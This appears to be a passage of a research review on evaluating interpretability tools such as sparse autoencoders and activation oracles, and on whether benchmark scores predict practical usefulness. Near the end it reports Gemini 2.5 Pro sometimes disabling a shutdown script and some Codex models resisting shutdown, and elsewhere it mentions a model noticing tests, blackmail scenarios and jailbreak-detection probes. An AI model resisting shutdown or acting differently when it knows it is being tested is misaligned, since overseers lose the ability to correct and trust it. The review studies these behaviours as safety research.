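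Whether probing gains carry over to behavioural tasks can depend on which methods are compared. Someone choosing between two SAE architectures needs to know whether scores transfer across architectures, while a team adjusting the sparsity of one architecture needs evidence from versions of that architecture. Suppose every version of one architecture scores about 0.8 on probing and auditors using it succeed half the time, while every version of another scores about 0.6 and auditors using it succeed a fifth of the time. Probing scores and audit success would correlate strongly across all the versions, but small differences in probing scores might still be useless for choosing between versions of the same architecture.

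A team deciding whether to train a method for longer needs evidence from checkpoints of a single training run. This evidence is easy to misread because many things change steadily during training, so two measures can rise together for unrelated reasons. Ten checkpoints from one run are also much weaker evidence than ten separately trained methods.

### Do SAEs with clearer features steer better?

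Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs to find out whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained one SAE for each combination of three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five architectures (BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK) and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features. The study doesn't cover Matryoshka, the architecture that did best on SAEBench.

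Their measure of interpretability was SAEBench's automated interpretation score, which tests a language model's descriptions of 1,000 features. For steering, they chose 100 of these features at random and used each feature's direction to push the model towards the concept in its description. A language model rated the resulting replies from 0 to 2 on three qualities: whether they included the concept (C), followed the user's instruction (I) and were fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

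steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A reply that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but a reply that scores zero on any quality gets zero. A method therefore can't do well by making the model repeat the concept while ignoring the question. The researchers tried six steering strengths for each feature on five instructions, then tested the best strength on five other instructions.

They compared the two scores with Kendall's correlation, which considers every pair of SAEs:

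τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs that both scores rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. The researchers used a version that corrects for ties. Across all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

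This correlation shows some transfer, but too little to justify choosing an SAE for steering by this score alone. Shared errors may have inflated it, because both scores depend on the same descriptions. A wrong description will be a poor guide to what activates the feature, and the steered replies are also less likely to match it. Noise would have lowered the correlation, especially since the researchers trained only one SAE for each combination.

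Wang and colleagues suspected that the correlation was weak because many features have little effect on what a model writes. They therefore looked for features that change the model's confidence in its next token. In the setting they used, confidence depends only on the probability of the most likely token, p:

change in confidence score = −ln(p after steering) − (−ln(p before steering))

If steering raised p from 0.5 to 0.8, the score would fall by 0.47, from 0.69 to 0.22. The researchers ranked features by the size of this change, in either direction, then tested several groups of high-ranking features and kept the best group for each SAE. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B and from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen.

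After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering almost disappeared. The table gives Kendall's τ across all the SAEs and its average within groups of SAEs that shared a characteristic.

| SAEs compared | τ before selection | τ after selection |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Same architecture | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Same sparsity | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Same language model | 0.33 | 0.05 |

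The figure for SAEs with the same sparsity is the closest to a comparison between architectures. It is 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.36, so it could easily be zero. Figures for individual sparsity levels range widely, from 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs to −0.22 for those with about 520 active features. The groups with the same architecture or sparsity still mix three language models, so none of these figures shows which architecture to use on one model at one level of sparsity.

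The fall to 0.08 is weaker evidence than it appears for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability doesn't matter for the features that steer best. Their interpretability score is still an average over the whole SAE, while the new steering score covers only the selected features. An SAE could have thousands of obscure features and a few clear ones that steer well. A direct test would compare the interpretability and steering scores of the selected features. The intervals before and after selection also overlap, and they were calculated as if the SAEs were independent. Many share a language model or an architecture, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

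### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Wang and colleagues used the steering test from AxBench, a benchmark that Wu et al. developed. AxBench scores methods on both detecting a concept and steering towards it, so the two rankings can be compared across very different methods.

The concepts came from an online catalogue of SAE features, with 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote examples that contained it, and the Gemma model's ordinary replies served as examples without it. The detection test also included misleading examples that used a related word in a different sense. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 examples.

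Both tests covered nine methods. Difference in means and the linear probe find a direction that distinguishes texts with the concept from texts without it. Difference in means subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other, while the probe learns the weights that best classify the examples. The supervised steering vector learns a direction that makes the model more likely to generate the examples containing the concept. ReFT-r1, a new method from the same researchers, learns one direction for both detection and steering. PCA finds the direction in which activations vary most, and linear artificial tomography (LAT) does the same for the differences between pairs of activations.

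One version of the SAE method uses the feature that the catalogue lists for the concept, and the other uses the feature that best detects the concept in the training examples. The prompting method detects a concept by having a language model rate whether the text contains it, and steers by having the language model write an instruction telling Gemma to include it.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Rank | Steering (0–2) | Rank |
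|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 1 | 0.239 | 3 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 2 | 0.098 | 8 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 3 | 0.543 | 2 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 4 | 0.894 | 1 |
| SAE, best detector | 0.917 | 5 | 0.157 | 5 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 6 | 0.026 | 9 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 7 | 0.127 | 6 |
| SAE, catalogue feature | 0.695 | 8 | 0.165 | 4 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 9 | 0.105 | 7 |

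The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.33, well below the roughly 0.70 required for significance with nine methods. It also depends heavily on which methods the benchmark includes, and would be 0.75 without the linear probe and the supervised steering vector. These averages are therefore not enough to determine how well detection transfers to steering in general, but they do show that a method can be excellent at one and poor at the other. The top three methods were statistically indistinguishable on detection, yet one of them, ReFT-r1, scored more than five times as high on steering as another, the linear probe.

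A probe that detects a concept well can still fail when used for steering. Suppose, for simplicity, that an activation has only two numbers. The first is the strength of the concept plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the concept exactly, so the best probe has weights of 1 and −1. But the concept affects only the first number. Steering with the probe's weights also lowers the second, which the concept never does, and may push the model into a state it doesn't normally enter. The difference in means between examples with and without the concept avoids this problem if the noise has the same average in both groups. The noise then cancels out, leaving a direction that affects only the first number.

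A commenter on Google DeepMind's SAE results reports the same pattern from an earlier project, where linear probes classified well but were no use for steering, while difference in means worked for both. In AxBench, however, difference in means scored only 0.239 on steering, so choosing a better direction solves only part of the problem.

The two SAE versions give a closer comparison because they use the same SAEs and differ only in the feature chosen. Choosing the best detector raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering, where the score fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157.

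### A case where good detectors did steer well

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about SAEs. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature in Gemma-2-9B, they used the fraction of a post's tokens that activated the feature to predict the post's tags. They kept up to 50 of the best matches between features and tags in each forum and tested whether those features could steer the model towards the matching topics.

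On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights. LoRA had scored about 0.6 on this model in AxBench, compared with less than 0.2 for SAEs. Prompting still did better. The selection procedure included a check that each feature affected the model's output, but removing it reduced steering scores only modestly. Choosing features mainly by how well they classified text was therefore enough to find many that steered well.

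This seems to contradict AxBench, but the two studies selected different things. Wu et al. fixed the concepts in advance and took the best feature for each, even if none matched well. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, which also determined which concepts they tested. Many of their tags were broad, popular topics, which may be easier to steer towards by any method, and prompting scores rose too. To check whether simpler labels explained the improvement, Jørgensen and Hansen used the original catalogue labels for both their selected features and a random set. The selected features still steered better, which is reasonable evidence that a close match between a feature and a concept helps steering.

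The study compares only the best matches with random features, so it doesn't show that small gains in classification lead to small gains in steering. It also used a different steering method, setting each feature to a fixed value instead of adding its direction to the activation. SAEs with many active features steered about as well as those with few, so the study didn't find the benefit from sparser SAEs that Wang and colleagues' results might suggest.

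Problems with the language model that judges the replies could also hide some transfer. Jørgensen and Hansen found replies that clearly matched the intended topic, or came close to it, but scored zero on whether they included the concept. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people would give some replies higher marks than the model did, although it found no clear bias for or against a particular method.

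### Following NLAs through training

Training an NLA improves its reconstruction of activations, so comparing checkpoints shows whether better reconstruction makes its descriptions more useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this for three Claude models: Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They used five evaluations in which they could tell from the context what an activation should contain, and plotted each score against the fraction of variance explained (FVE).

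Scores on the five evaluations improved as reconstruction did, but some gains were small. Much of the Opus 4.6 NLA's ability on a classification test came from its initial training, in which it learned to imitate summaries written by another Claude model. Later training raised its score only from 83% to 86%, although FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs. The researchers suggest that the missing information may not be in the activation or may be hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy.

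However, of the three NLAs compared, the Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE throughout training and the best results on four of the five evaluations. Anyone choosing among them by FVE would have rejected the one with the most informative descriptions.

This is weak evidence against transfer because each NLA reads a different language model. Opus 4.6 may store more of the relevant information in its activations than the Haiku models do. The NLA also starts as a copy of the model it reads, so the Opus version may be better at drawing conclusions from an imperfect reading. FVE is relative to how much each model's activations vary, so 0.7 on one model doesn't represent the same amount of information as 0.7 on another. The three NLAs also differed in training time and settings. A fair test would be to train several NLAs on the same model, with different designs and random starts, and compare how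 well each reconstructs activations with how well it performs on behavioural tasks.

In early experiments without the initial training on summaries, some NLAs began to produce garbled text even as their FVE rose. The researchers also found informally that removing a step from the reward calculation gave much better writing at the same FVE. Reconstruction therefore can't be a complete guide to the quality of a description. Even in the successful runs, writing quality declined during training, and the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat.

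The five evaluations also differ from behavioural tasks. The researchers acknowledge that a language model would probably do well on all five if it could read the original text. The model with the hidden reward-model objective is a slightly closer test. As training progressed, the NLA's descriptions of that model mentioned the objective more often, but with an unexplained spike about halfway through. The researchers ran the auditing game with finished NLAs, so it is still unclear whether each improvement in reconstruction would have helped an auditor win more often.

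They also tested whether NLA training helps a model answer questions about activations. They trained the Opus 4.6 NLA from four stages of its training into activation oracles, using the same question-and-answer data each time. All four did better than an oracle made directly from Opus 4.6, but more NLA training did not steadily improve the results, and the version with only the initial training sometimes did best. Small changes in question wording could shift scores by 10%, so noise may hide some of the trend. Still, the experiment suggests that learning to read activations at all helps with related tasks, while further gains in reconstruction may not.

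### Can better SAEs detect harmful requests?

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to use SAEs to detect harmful user requests, even those containing jailbreaks, which are text intended to get around the model's safety training. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to do well on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would have less opportunity to learn irrelevant patterns than a probe that used the whole activation.

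Both kinds of probe were trained on activations from Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful prompts had one of four jailbreaks added. Other prompts looked harmful but were harmless, such as those that only asked the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a dangerous request in capital letters.

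Linear probes on the full activations were nearly perfect, even on new prompts. A probe with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. The team suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too few conversations, but training them further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The small number of features was not the only problem. An ordinary linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation also did significantly worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some information about harmful intent. A good overall reconstruction score doesn't prevent this. If a concept accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, an SAE can explain 95% of the variance and still lose that concept entirely.

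The comparison slightly understated the usefulness of SAEs, because they had helped the team notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. After the team removed these differences, the ordinary probes could no longer rely on them either.

Researchers disagree about how much they can conclude about SAEs from the result. Marks, who worked on the original auditing game, argues that even an SAE that separated activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes. He sees the experiment as a test of whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, because it suggests that they failed to find the right concepts. The researcher added that other failed applications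 and known faults in SAEs had also reduced the team's confidence in them.

This result is limited evidence about transfer because it compares SAEs with ordinary probes rather than better SAEs with worse ones. Every improvement in reconstruction could carry over to task performance, and all the SAEs could still do worse than a simple probe. Comparisons between SAE designs are more relevant. Subhash and Josh found no significant trend across eight designs and concluded that reconstruction loss may not be a good proxy for performance on useful tasks. But with only eight designs, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate trend.

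The test is also limited because its labels describe the user's intent, not what the model does. A harmful prompt keeps its label whether the model refuses or complies, so the test is a probing measure with a practical use, not a behavioural task. In the discussion that Marks joined, another commenter suggested using the probes to predict whether the model would refuse. The model might use a concept of harm that differs slightly from the dataset's. An SAE that captured the model's concept could do worse than a linear probe on DeepMind's test but better at predicting refusals.

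### Do behavioural gains improve probing scores?

Correlation is symmetric, so Wang and colleagues' results also mean that SAEs that steer better tend to have only slightly more interpretable features. But the results don't show how deliberately improving a method's behavioural score would affect its probing scores, and there is very little evidence on that question.

The closest case in AxBench is the supervised steering vector, which was trained only to make the model write about a concept but also detected concepts well, with an AUC of 0.912. However, it was the worst method for steering, so its detection score can't count as the result of a behavioural gain. Its poor steering may be partly due to the set-up, because AxBench did not scale its direction in the same way as those of the other supervised methods. ReFT-r1 did well at both detection and steering, but it was trained for both,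 so its results show only that the two goals are compatible.

Behavioural performance can also improve without changing a probing score. Wang and colleagues roughly doubled their steering scores by choosing better features from the same SAEs. The SAEs' reconstruction error, sparsity and average interpretability stayed the same, so a benchmark that scores whole SAEs would not show the improvement.

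Some changes may improve one score and harm another. When Smith and colleagues trained SAEs further on chat data, the SAEs got better at detecting harmful requests. When they also reset some features before this training, automated interpretation scores could fall. They suspect that the new features had too little training, and that the replaced features would have raised those scores despite being no use for this task. Detecting harmful requests is itself a probing measure here, so the example is only an analogy for what might happen with a behavioural task.

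A direct test would start with many versions of the same tool and train half of them with feedback from a behavioural task. The other half would receive the same amount of extra training without that feedback. Researchers would then confirm the behavioural gain on new examples and compare the two groups' probing scores. If the first group did not score higher, the probing measures would not be capturing what made the tool more useful.

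## Should methods be optimised against a panel of tasks or a single measure?

Probing scores predict usefulness inconsistently, so a team that wants useful methods could tune them on behavioural tasks instead. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team made a widely discussed case for judging research by performance on tasks. One reason was its experience in 2024, when it relied mainly on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity and learned little from it.

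### The argument for tasks

Google DeepMind's team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work, to turn out well for humanity, and it wants its research to be useful within about ten years. Its argument doesn't depend entirely on either aim. The team thinks that people who only want to understand networks should also check their ideas against objective tests, and that frequent feedback speeds up research even if AGI is 20 years away.

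The next premise is that researchers easily fool themselves, because an explanation can be satisfying without being true or useful. They therefore need evidence from outside the theory. The systems that worry them most don't exist yet, so in practice this evidence comes from results on proxy tasks. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to their goal.

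The team thinks reconstruction error fails this test because a perfect reconstruction seems unrealistic and a merely lower error is hard to interpret. It concludes that researchers should judge methods by their results on tasks, try simple methods such as prompting and probes first, and develop new ones only when those fail.

The team had adopted SAEs hoping to get a readable version of any activation, which would have made many other problems easier. It showed that SAEs still worked on very large models, and it designed architectures with lower error at the same sparsity. But in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper on SAEs by Bricken and colleagues, the team learned little about whether its original hope was realistic.

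The team learned more from specific tasks. SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar harmful requests, and SAEs also worked poorly for removing knowledge from a model. SAEs were better at revealing things nobody had thought to look for. For example, researchers studying false answers found features that track whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts or refuse to answer simple questions. The team concluded that SAEs are useful for discovery, but that a purpose-built dataset works better once researchers know what they want to study. It cut back its SAE research because the benefits didn't justify the field's level of investment.

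This history is good evidence that the team couldn't answer its main question by measuring reconstruction error. It is weaker evidence that tuning on tasks produces better methods, because the tasks mainly helped the team decide to stop and didn't lead it to a better SAE.

The team wants each project to have a task suited to its goal, rather than a fixed panel, and warns against treating that task as a benchmark to optimise blindly. Its argument therefore supports using tasks over reconstruction error, but the case for several tasks over one needs other reasons, such as noise and shortcuts.

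One commenter objects to the whole approach because major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work around its practical benefits. The team accepts that this might be true and that some researchers should work this way. Its compromise is to let people explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that tests what they found.

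### The advantages of a single measure

A single measure such as reconstruction error takes little enough compute to be calculated at every training step. AuditBench, by contrast, ran 896 audits for each of its 13 sets of tools, 11,648 in total. Comparing 20 versions of one tool at the same scale would require nearly 18,000 more.

Reconstruction error can also serve as a training objective, because small changes to the weights produce small changes in the error, which the training algorithm can use to adjust the weights. An audit gives only a success or a failure at the end of a long conversation. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could in principle use these outcomes, but it would need an enormous number of audits.

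Results on a single measure are easier to compare because researchers don't have to agree on how to weight the tasks. They may also be more precise. Chanin found that reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly than any other score he tested. On nine other settings, including k-sparse probing at k = 1, a different version scored best for each of the three random starts. Tests that noisy will miss the small improvements through which SAEs usually progress.

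These advantages matter most for training. SAEs, NLAs and activation oracles all need an objective that works on huge amounts of unlabelled data. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Steinhardt (2025) replies to Google DeepMind and advocates of full reverse-engineering that each is right about something important and misses something. His post introduces predictive concept decoders, part of a family of methods that train one model to explain another's activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer and colleagues place their work in this family and expect the largest future gains to come from a better unsupervised training task.

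But they warn that a falling training loss doesn't always mean a more capable oracle. Oracles improve very predictably at guessing nearby words as they train, but they may only be learning surface patterns in text. A developer still needs other tests to choose the training data, the layers to read and the other settings for which the loss is a poor guide.

### Tuning activation oracles on AObench

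Bauer and colleagues built AObench to make these choices. It has 11 tasks:

| Task | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|
| Activation sensitivity | Change its answer when identical tokens come from different contexts |
| Hallucination | Avoid inventing details about the model's reasoning |
| Missing information | Notice that a problem lacks a necessary fact |
| Sycophancy | Recognise a sycophantic reply |
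| Taboo | Name the secret word that a model avoids saying |
| PersonaQA | Answer questions about the instructions shaping the model's behaviour |
| MMLU prediction | Predict the model's answer to an exam question if it had to stop reasoning now |
| Number prediction | Give the numbers in a calculation |
| Vagueness | Describe the reasoning in specific, testable terms |
| Domain confusion | Identify the subject of the problem |
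| Backtracking | Predict whether the model is about to revise its reasoning |

Guessing gets half the answers right on a balanced yes-or-no task but only a quarter on a task with four options, so a plain average would mix unlike numbers. AObench adjusts its scores for chance. The usual formula is:

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Accuracy can be rescaled so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect. On this scale, an accuracy of 62% on a yes-or-no task becomes (0.62 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.24, and 43% on a task with four options becomes (0.43 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.24.

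The original oracle recipe scored 0.244. The researchers then changed one part of the recipe at a time, training every oracle on 50 million tokens at the same learning rate.

| Training recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Original with new text for the word-prediction task | 0.274 |
| Original with new questions and answers | 0.310 |
| All changes together | 0.435 |

The new questions were the largest single improvement and account for about a third of the total gain. The old ones were often about details of a complicated prompt that the activations might not contain, so training on them could teach an oracle to guess. For the new set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

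The new text for the word-prediction task came from the target model's own reasoning instead of web pages. The full recipe also used activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one and injected them into the oracle more strongly.

Most of the 11 tasks improved, and no single task accounted for the gain. The researchers trained three copies of the oracle for each of the main comparisons, so luck is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.244 to 0.310. Even so, they call the improvements marginal in capability and substantial in ease of use. The adjusted vagueness score, for example, rose from 0.076 to 0.205. An average can therefore rise by almost 80% when an oracle becomes much more pleasant to use but only slightly better at reading activations.

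The team that built the panel also tuned the oracle on it, and reports no results on tasks kept out of development. The training data also became more like the test. Its new questions are about chains of thought, as are several AObench tasks, and the researchers designed both to be answerable from activations but hard to answer from text. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to this kind of question, and testing the oracle on unrelated tasks from another team would show how much.

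Training on specific tasks was less successful. When the researchers trained oracles on the reasoning tasks from Ivanova and colleagues, the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. An oracle is a full language model, so it uses more compute than a probe to answer the same question. The extra compute is worthwhile only if the oracle can also answer many other questions, and narrow training puts that at risk. In related experiments, oracles trained on one type of task at a time lost the ability to do the others. The researchers recommend that at least 10% of the data at every stage come from other tasks.

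The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, using a language model to reward answers that were specific, followed instructions and changed when the activations came from a different context. These criteria closely resemble some of the AObench tasks. Some scores rose and others fell, and the researchers doubt that the training made the oracle more useful. They blame the difficulty of getting a language model to tell good answers from bad ones, so a better judge might give better results.

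### Picking the best of ten

A team can improve its score without improving its method if it tries enough versions. Suppose it trains ten equally good SAEs and scores each one once, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation s. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54s above the true value. For TPP with 50 features removed, Chanin measured s as 0.021, so the winner would look better than the rest by:

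1.54 × 0.021 ≈ 0.032

The tested SAE averaged 0.094 on this measure, so luck alone would produce an apparent improvement of about a third. This error grows slowly as more versions are tried. With 100 equally good versions, the highest score would be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.053, above the true value.

Averaging over several tasks reduces the noise. If nine tasks are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of s/√9, and the winner's false lead shrinks to:

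1.54 × 0.021 / √9 ≈ 0.011

Errors on different tasks are often related, for instance because the same language model grades them all. If the correlation between every pair of errors is r, the standard deviation of the average over k tasks becomes:

s × √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

With nine tasks whose errors correlate at r = 0.3, the standard error of the panel average is about 0.61s, where s is the standard error on one task. The false lead is then 0.020, compared with 0.011 if the errors were independent, so a panel graded by a single judge gives less protection than its size suggests.

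Noise also makes a team miss real improvements. Suppose the true quality of the ten versions varies with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the same versions are better on every task. If the team picks the winner on one task with s = 0.021, that winner will appear about 0.036 better than average but will really be only about 0.007 better. If the team uses the average of nine independent tasks, the real gain will be about 0.013, close to the 0.015 it could get with no noise.

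Running one test nine times with different random seeds would reduce seed noise as much as a panel would, and retesting the winner with fresh seeds would remove any lead it gained by chance. But if a test rewards the wrong thing, repeating it will reproduce the error, and only a different test can reveal it.

### What an average can hide

A developer who wants a single winner from a panel has to combine the scores, usually by averaging them. This made-up example uses scores adjusted for chance:

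| Task | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Discover a hidden behaviour | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Predict a decision | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Remove an unwanted behaviour | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Worst task | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Method A ranks first by average, although it is useless for changing a model. Method B ranks first if the developer compares methods by their worst task. A is still the better choice for someone who only wants to discover behaviours, so neither ranking suits everyone.

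Ranking methods by their worst task produces a tie if one task is impossible, because every method will score about zero on it. This could happen on AObench if a model never computes the number that an oracle has to report. Noise also makes the ranking slightly unfair to methods that are good at everything. If a method is equally good at nine tasks, its lowest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise below its true level. A method with one clear weakness is affected much less, because its lowest score almost always comes from the same task.

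The choice of tasks can matter as much as the way of combining them. Chanin cites Dehghani and colleagues, who found that using different subsets of the SuperGLUE language tests substantially changed the ranking of models. Adjusting for chance gives every task the same zero point but doesn't make gains equally valuable or difficult. If methods range from 0 to 0.8 on one task and from 0 to 0.1 on another, the first will largely determine the ranking.

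Composite scores can be hard to interpret even when they cover a single problem. AObench's overall hallucination score combines four tasks, including one about missing information and one about numbers. An oracle could raise this score by getting better at arithmetic while inventing just as many details about the model's reasoning.

Reporting every task separately avoids these problems, and Bauer and colleagues do this alongside their average. But a developer with 50 versions of a tool still needs a rule for choosing between them. A reasonable rule is to discard any version that clearly gets worse on any task, then pick the one with the best average from the rest. The threshold for "clearly" has to allow for noise. If each of nine unchanged tasks has a 2.5% chance of appearing to get worse, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 20% (1 − 0.975⁹). The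 developer should therefore repeat a failed test before rejecting a version.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Suppose a method's score is the sum of its real usefulness and its gain from a shortcut in the test. If ten versions vary independently in each, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for both, the winner will score about 0.11 above average but be only about 0.05 more useful. It would keep the full 0.11 lead on a retest, because the shortcut works every time. The problem may get worse as development continues, since a team that has run out of real improvements can still find better shortcuts.

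The attempt to reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests shows how optimising against a single measure could go wrong. According to Google DeepMind, many steering directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't make it more likely to blackmail anyone. A team that optimised for silence about tests would have had no way to choose between these directions. Optimising for more blackmail would have been worse, because the winning direction might simply have made a well-behaved model misbehave. Jack Lindsey, who led the work at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during research.

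Methods gain less from shortcuts on a panel, provided that the tasks don't share them. In the example above, averaging nine tasks that measure the same usefulness but have independent shortcuts would reduce the standard deviation of the shortcut component to 0.05/√9 ≈ 0.017. The winner would then score about 0.081 above average and be about 0.073 more useful than average.

Keeping some tasks out of development is a more direct safeguard. A team could tune an oracle on eight of AObench's tasks and test it on the other three only at the end. If the score rose by 0.19 on the eight tuning tasks and by 0.03 on the other three, most of the gain would probably be specific to the tuning tasks. However, three tasks give only a rough estimate, and the team could use them only once. AuditBench's overall success rates include the models used for tuning, which makes such a gap harder to see.

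New examples of a familiar task reveal whether a method has memorised the old ones, but they usually contain the same shortcuts. An out-of-distribution test can remove a shortcut tied to one kind of data, such as a style of moral anecdote. Only a different task can reveal a problem with the question itself. For example, if a method can pass every test of sycophancy by detecting uncertainty, more varied anecdotes won't expose the problem.

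Teams will also have to replace tasks over time. Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep looking for ways in which a task could diverge from their real goal, and to change it when it does. But the team gives no clear rule for recognising when a task has diverged, and researchers whose method is winning have little reason to check. Researchers could set a rule in advance, such as replacing a task when two successive versions of a method improve on it but not on held-out tasks, and another team could run the held-out tests. Replacing a task makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, so evaluators would also need to run some older methods on the new task.

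### Does a task rule out other explanations?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that even a well-chosen task may not be enough. They accept Google DeepMind's criticism of reconstruction and sparsity, but say that success on a task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out rival explanations of the model's internals. A rival explanation matters if it predicts the same success on the task but failure on the real goal.

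They use refusal as an example. A probe that predicts refusals from a model's activations doesn't show that those activations cause them. If changing the activations affects refusals, researchers have evidence that the activations are a cause, but they still don't know whether they are the only cause or whether the same change will work on new kinds of jailbreak. A claim about what would have happened in a particular conversation requires still more assumptions.

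In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. They attribute this mainly to unsettled terminology. For example, a researcher may write that a component "encodes" a concept after showing only that changing the component affects the output.

The objection is at least as damaging to a single measure. Let r be an encoder, q a decoder and a any reversible way of mixing the features. Applying a⁻¹ after the encoder and a before the decoder leaves the reconstruction exactly as it was:

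q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

One version of a method might have separate features for speech and music while another blends them, and reconstruction error doesn't show which is better. Requiring sparse features rules out many such mixtures, but more than one solution may remain.

Joshi and colleagues look for conditions that do provide such a guarantee. For example, a sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in various concepts. If the pairs vary enough, it provably recovers those concepts, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, it can't separate them. Researchers would therefore have to check that real data varies enough for the guarantee to hold.

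A method can work on new data without identifying anything inside the model. In the reasoning-termination test, a word-counting method trained only on other subjects beat every language-model monitor on maths problems. But the researchers knew this only because they tested it, and they had no guarantee that the method would work on a third kind of data. Joshi and colleagues are right that a theory of when a method fails would be valuable before deployment.

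They also say that their framework makes the failure of SAE probes on shifted data predictable. This claim would be more convincing if they had used the framework to predict which probes would fail before anyone ran the test. They acknowledge that the strongest kind of guarantee they describe is exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice. For now, their objection is more useful as advice on choosing tasks than as a reason to stop using them. If a method meant to detect sycophancy might be detecting uncertainty instead, the panel should include cases where the model is confident but defers to the user, and cases where it is unsure but doesn't defer.

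### Testing an explanation by its predictions

A similar concern is that tasks are too narrow to measure understanding. Google DeepMind's team replies that researchers can turn any explanation into a task by using it to predict the effect of a change and then making that change. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, removing that direction should stop the model from refusing, and it does.

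A less obvious example comes from the team's account of a project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, who compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. They found the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". They suspected that the base model could already backtrack but did not do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

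Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, show how a prediction can separate rival explanations. They imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el doctor", and a neuron that is active whenever it does so. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the data fit perfectly with the neuron responding to either profession or gender. The two explanations make different predictions about a female doctor or a male nurse, so testing those cases could show whether the model has learned a biased rule.

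This largely answers the objection from Joshi and colleagues, because it is a way to rule out a rival explanation with a task. But it rules out only rivals whose predictions turn out to be wrong, and someone has to think of a case where the explanations disagree. Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of the four families of methods they consider, which include SAEs and probes, clearly meets all three standards. They base this judgement on the literature, not on an experiment.

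A correct prediction about one model may not apply to another. Google DeepMind studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. After reading the model's chain of thought, the researchers suspected it was confused by conflicting instructions. They predicted it would comply if the prompt said that shutdown took priority, and it always complied. But Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown under the same instruction. A panel that tests each explanation on several models would make such exceptions easier to find.

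### The case for full reverse-engineering

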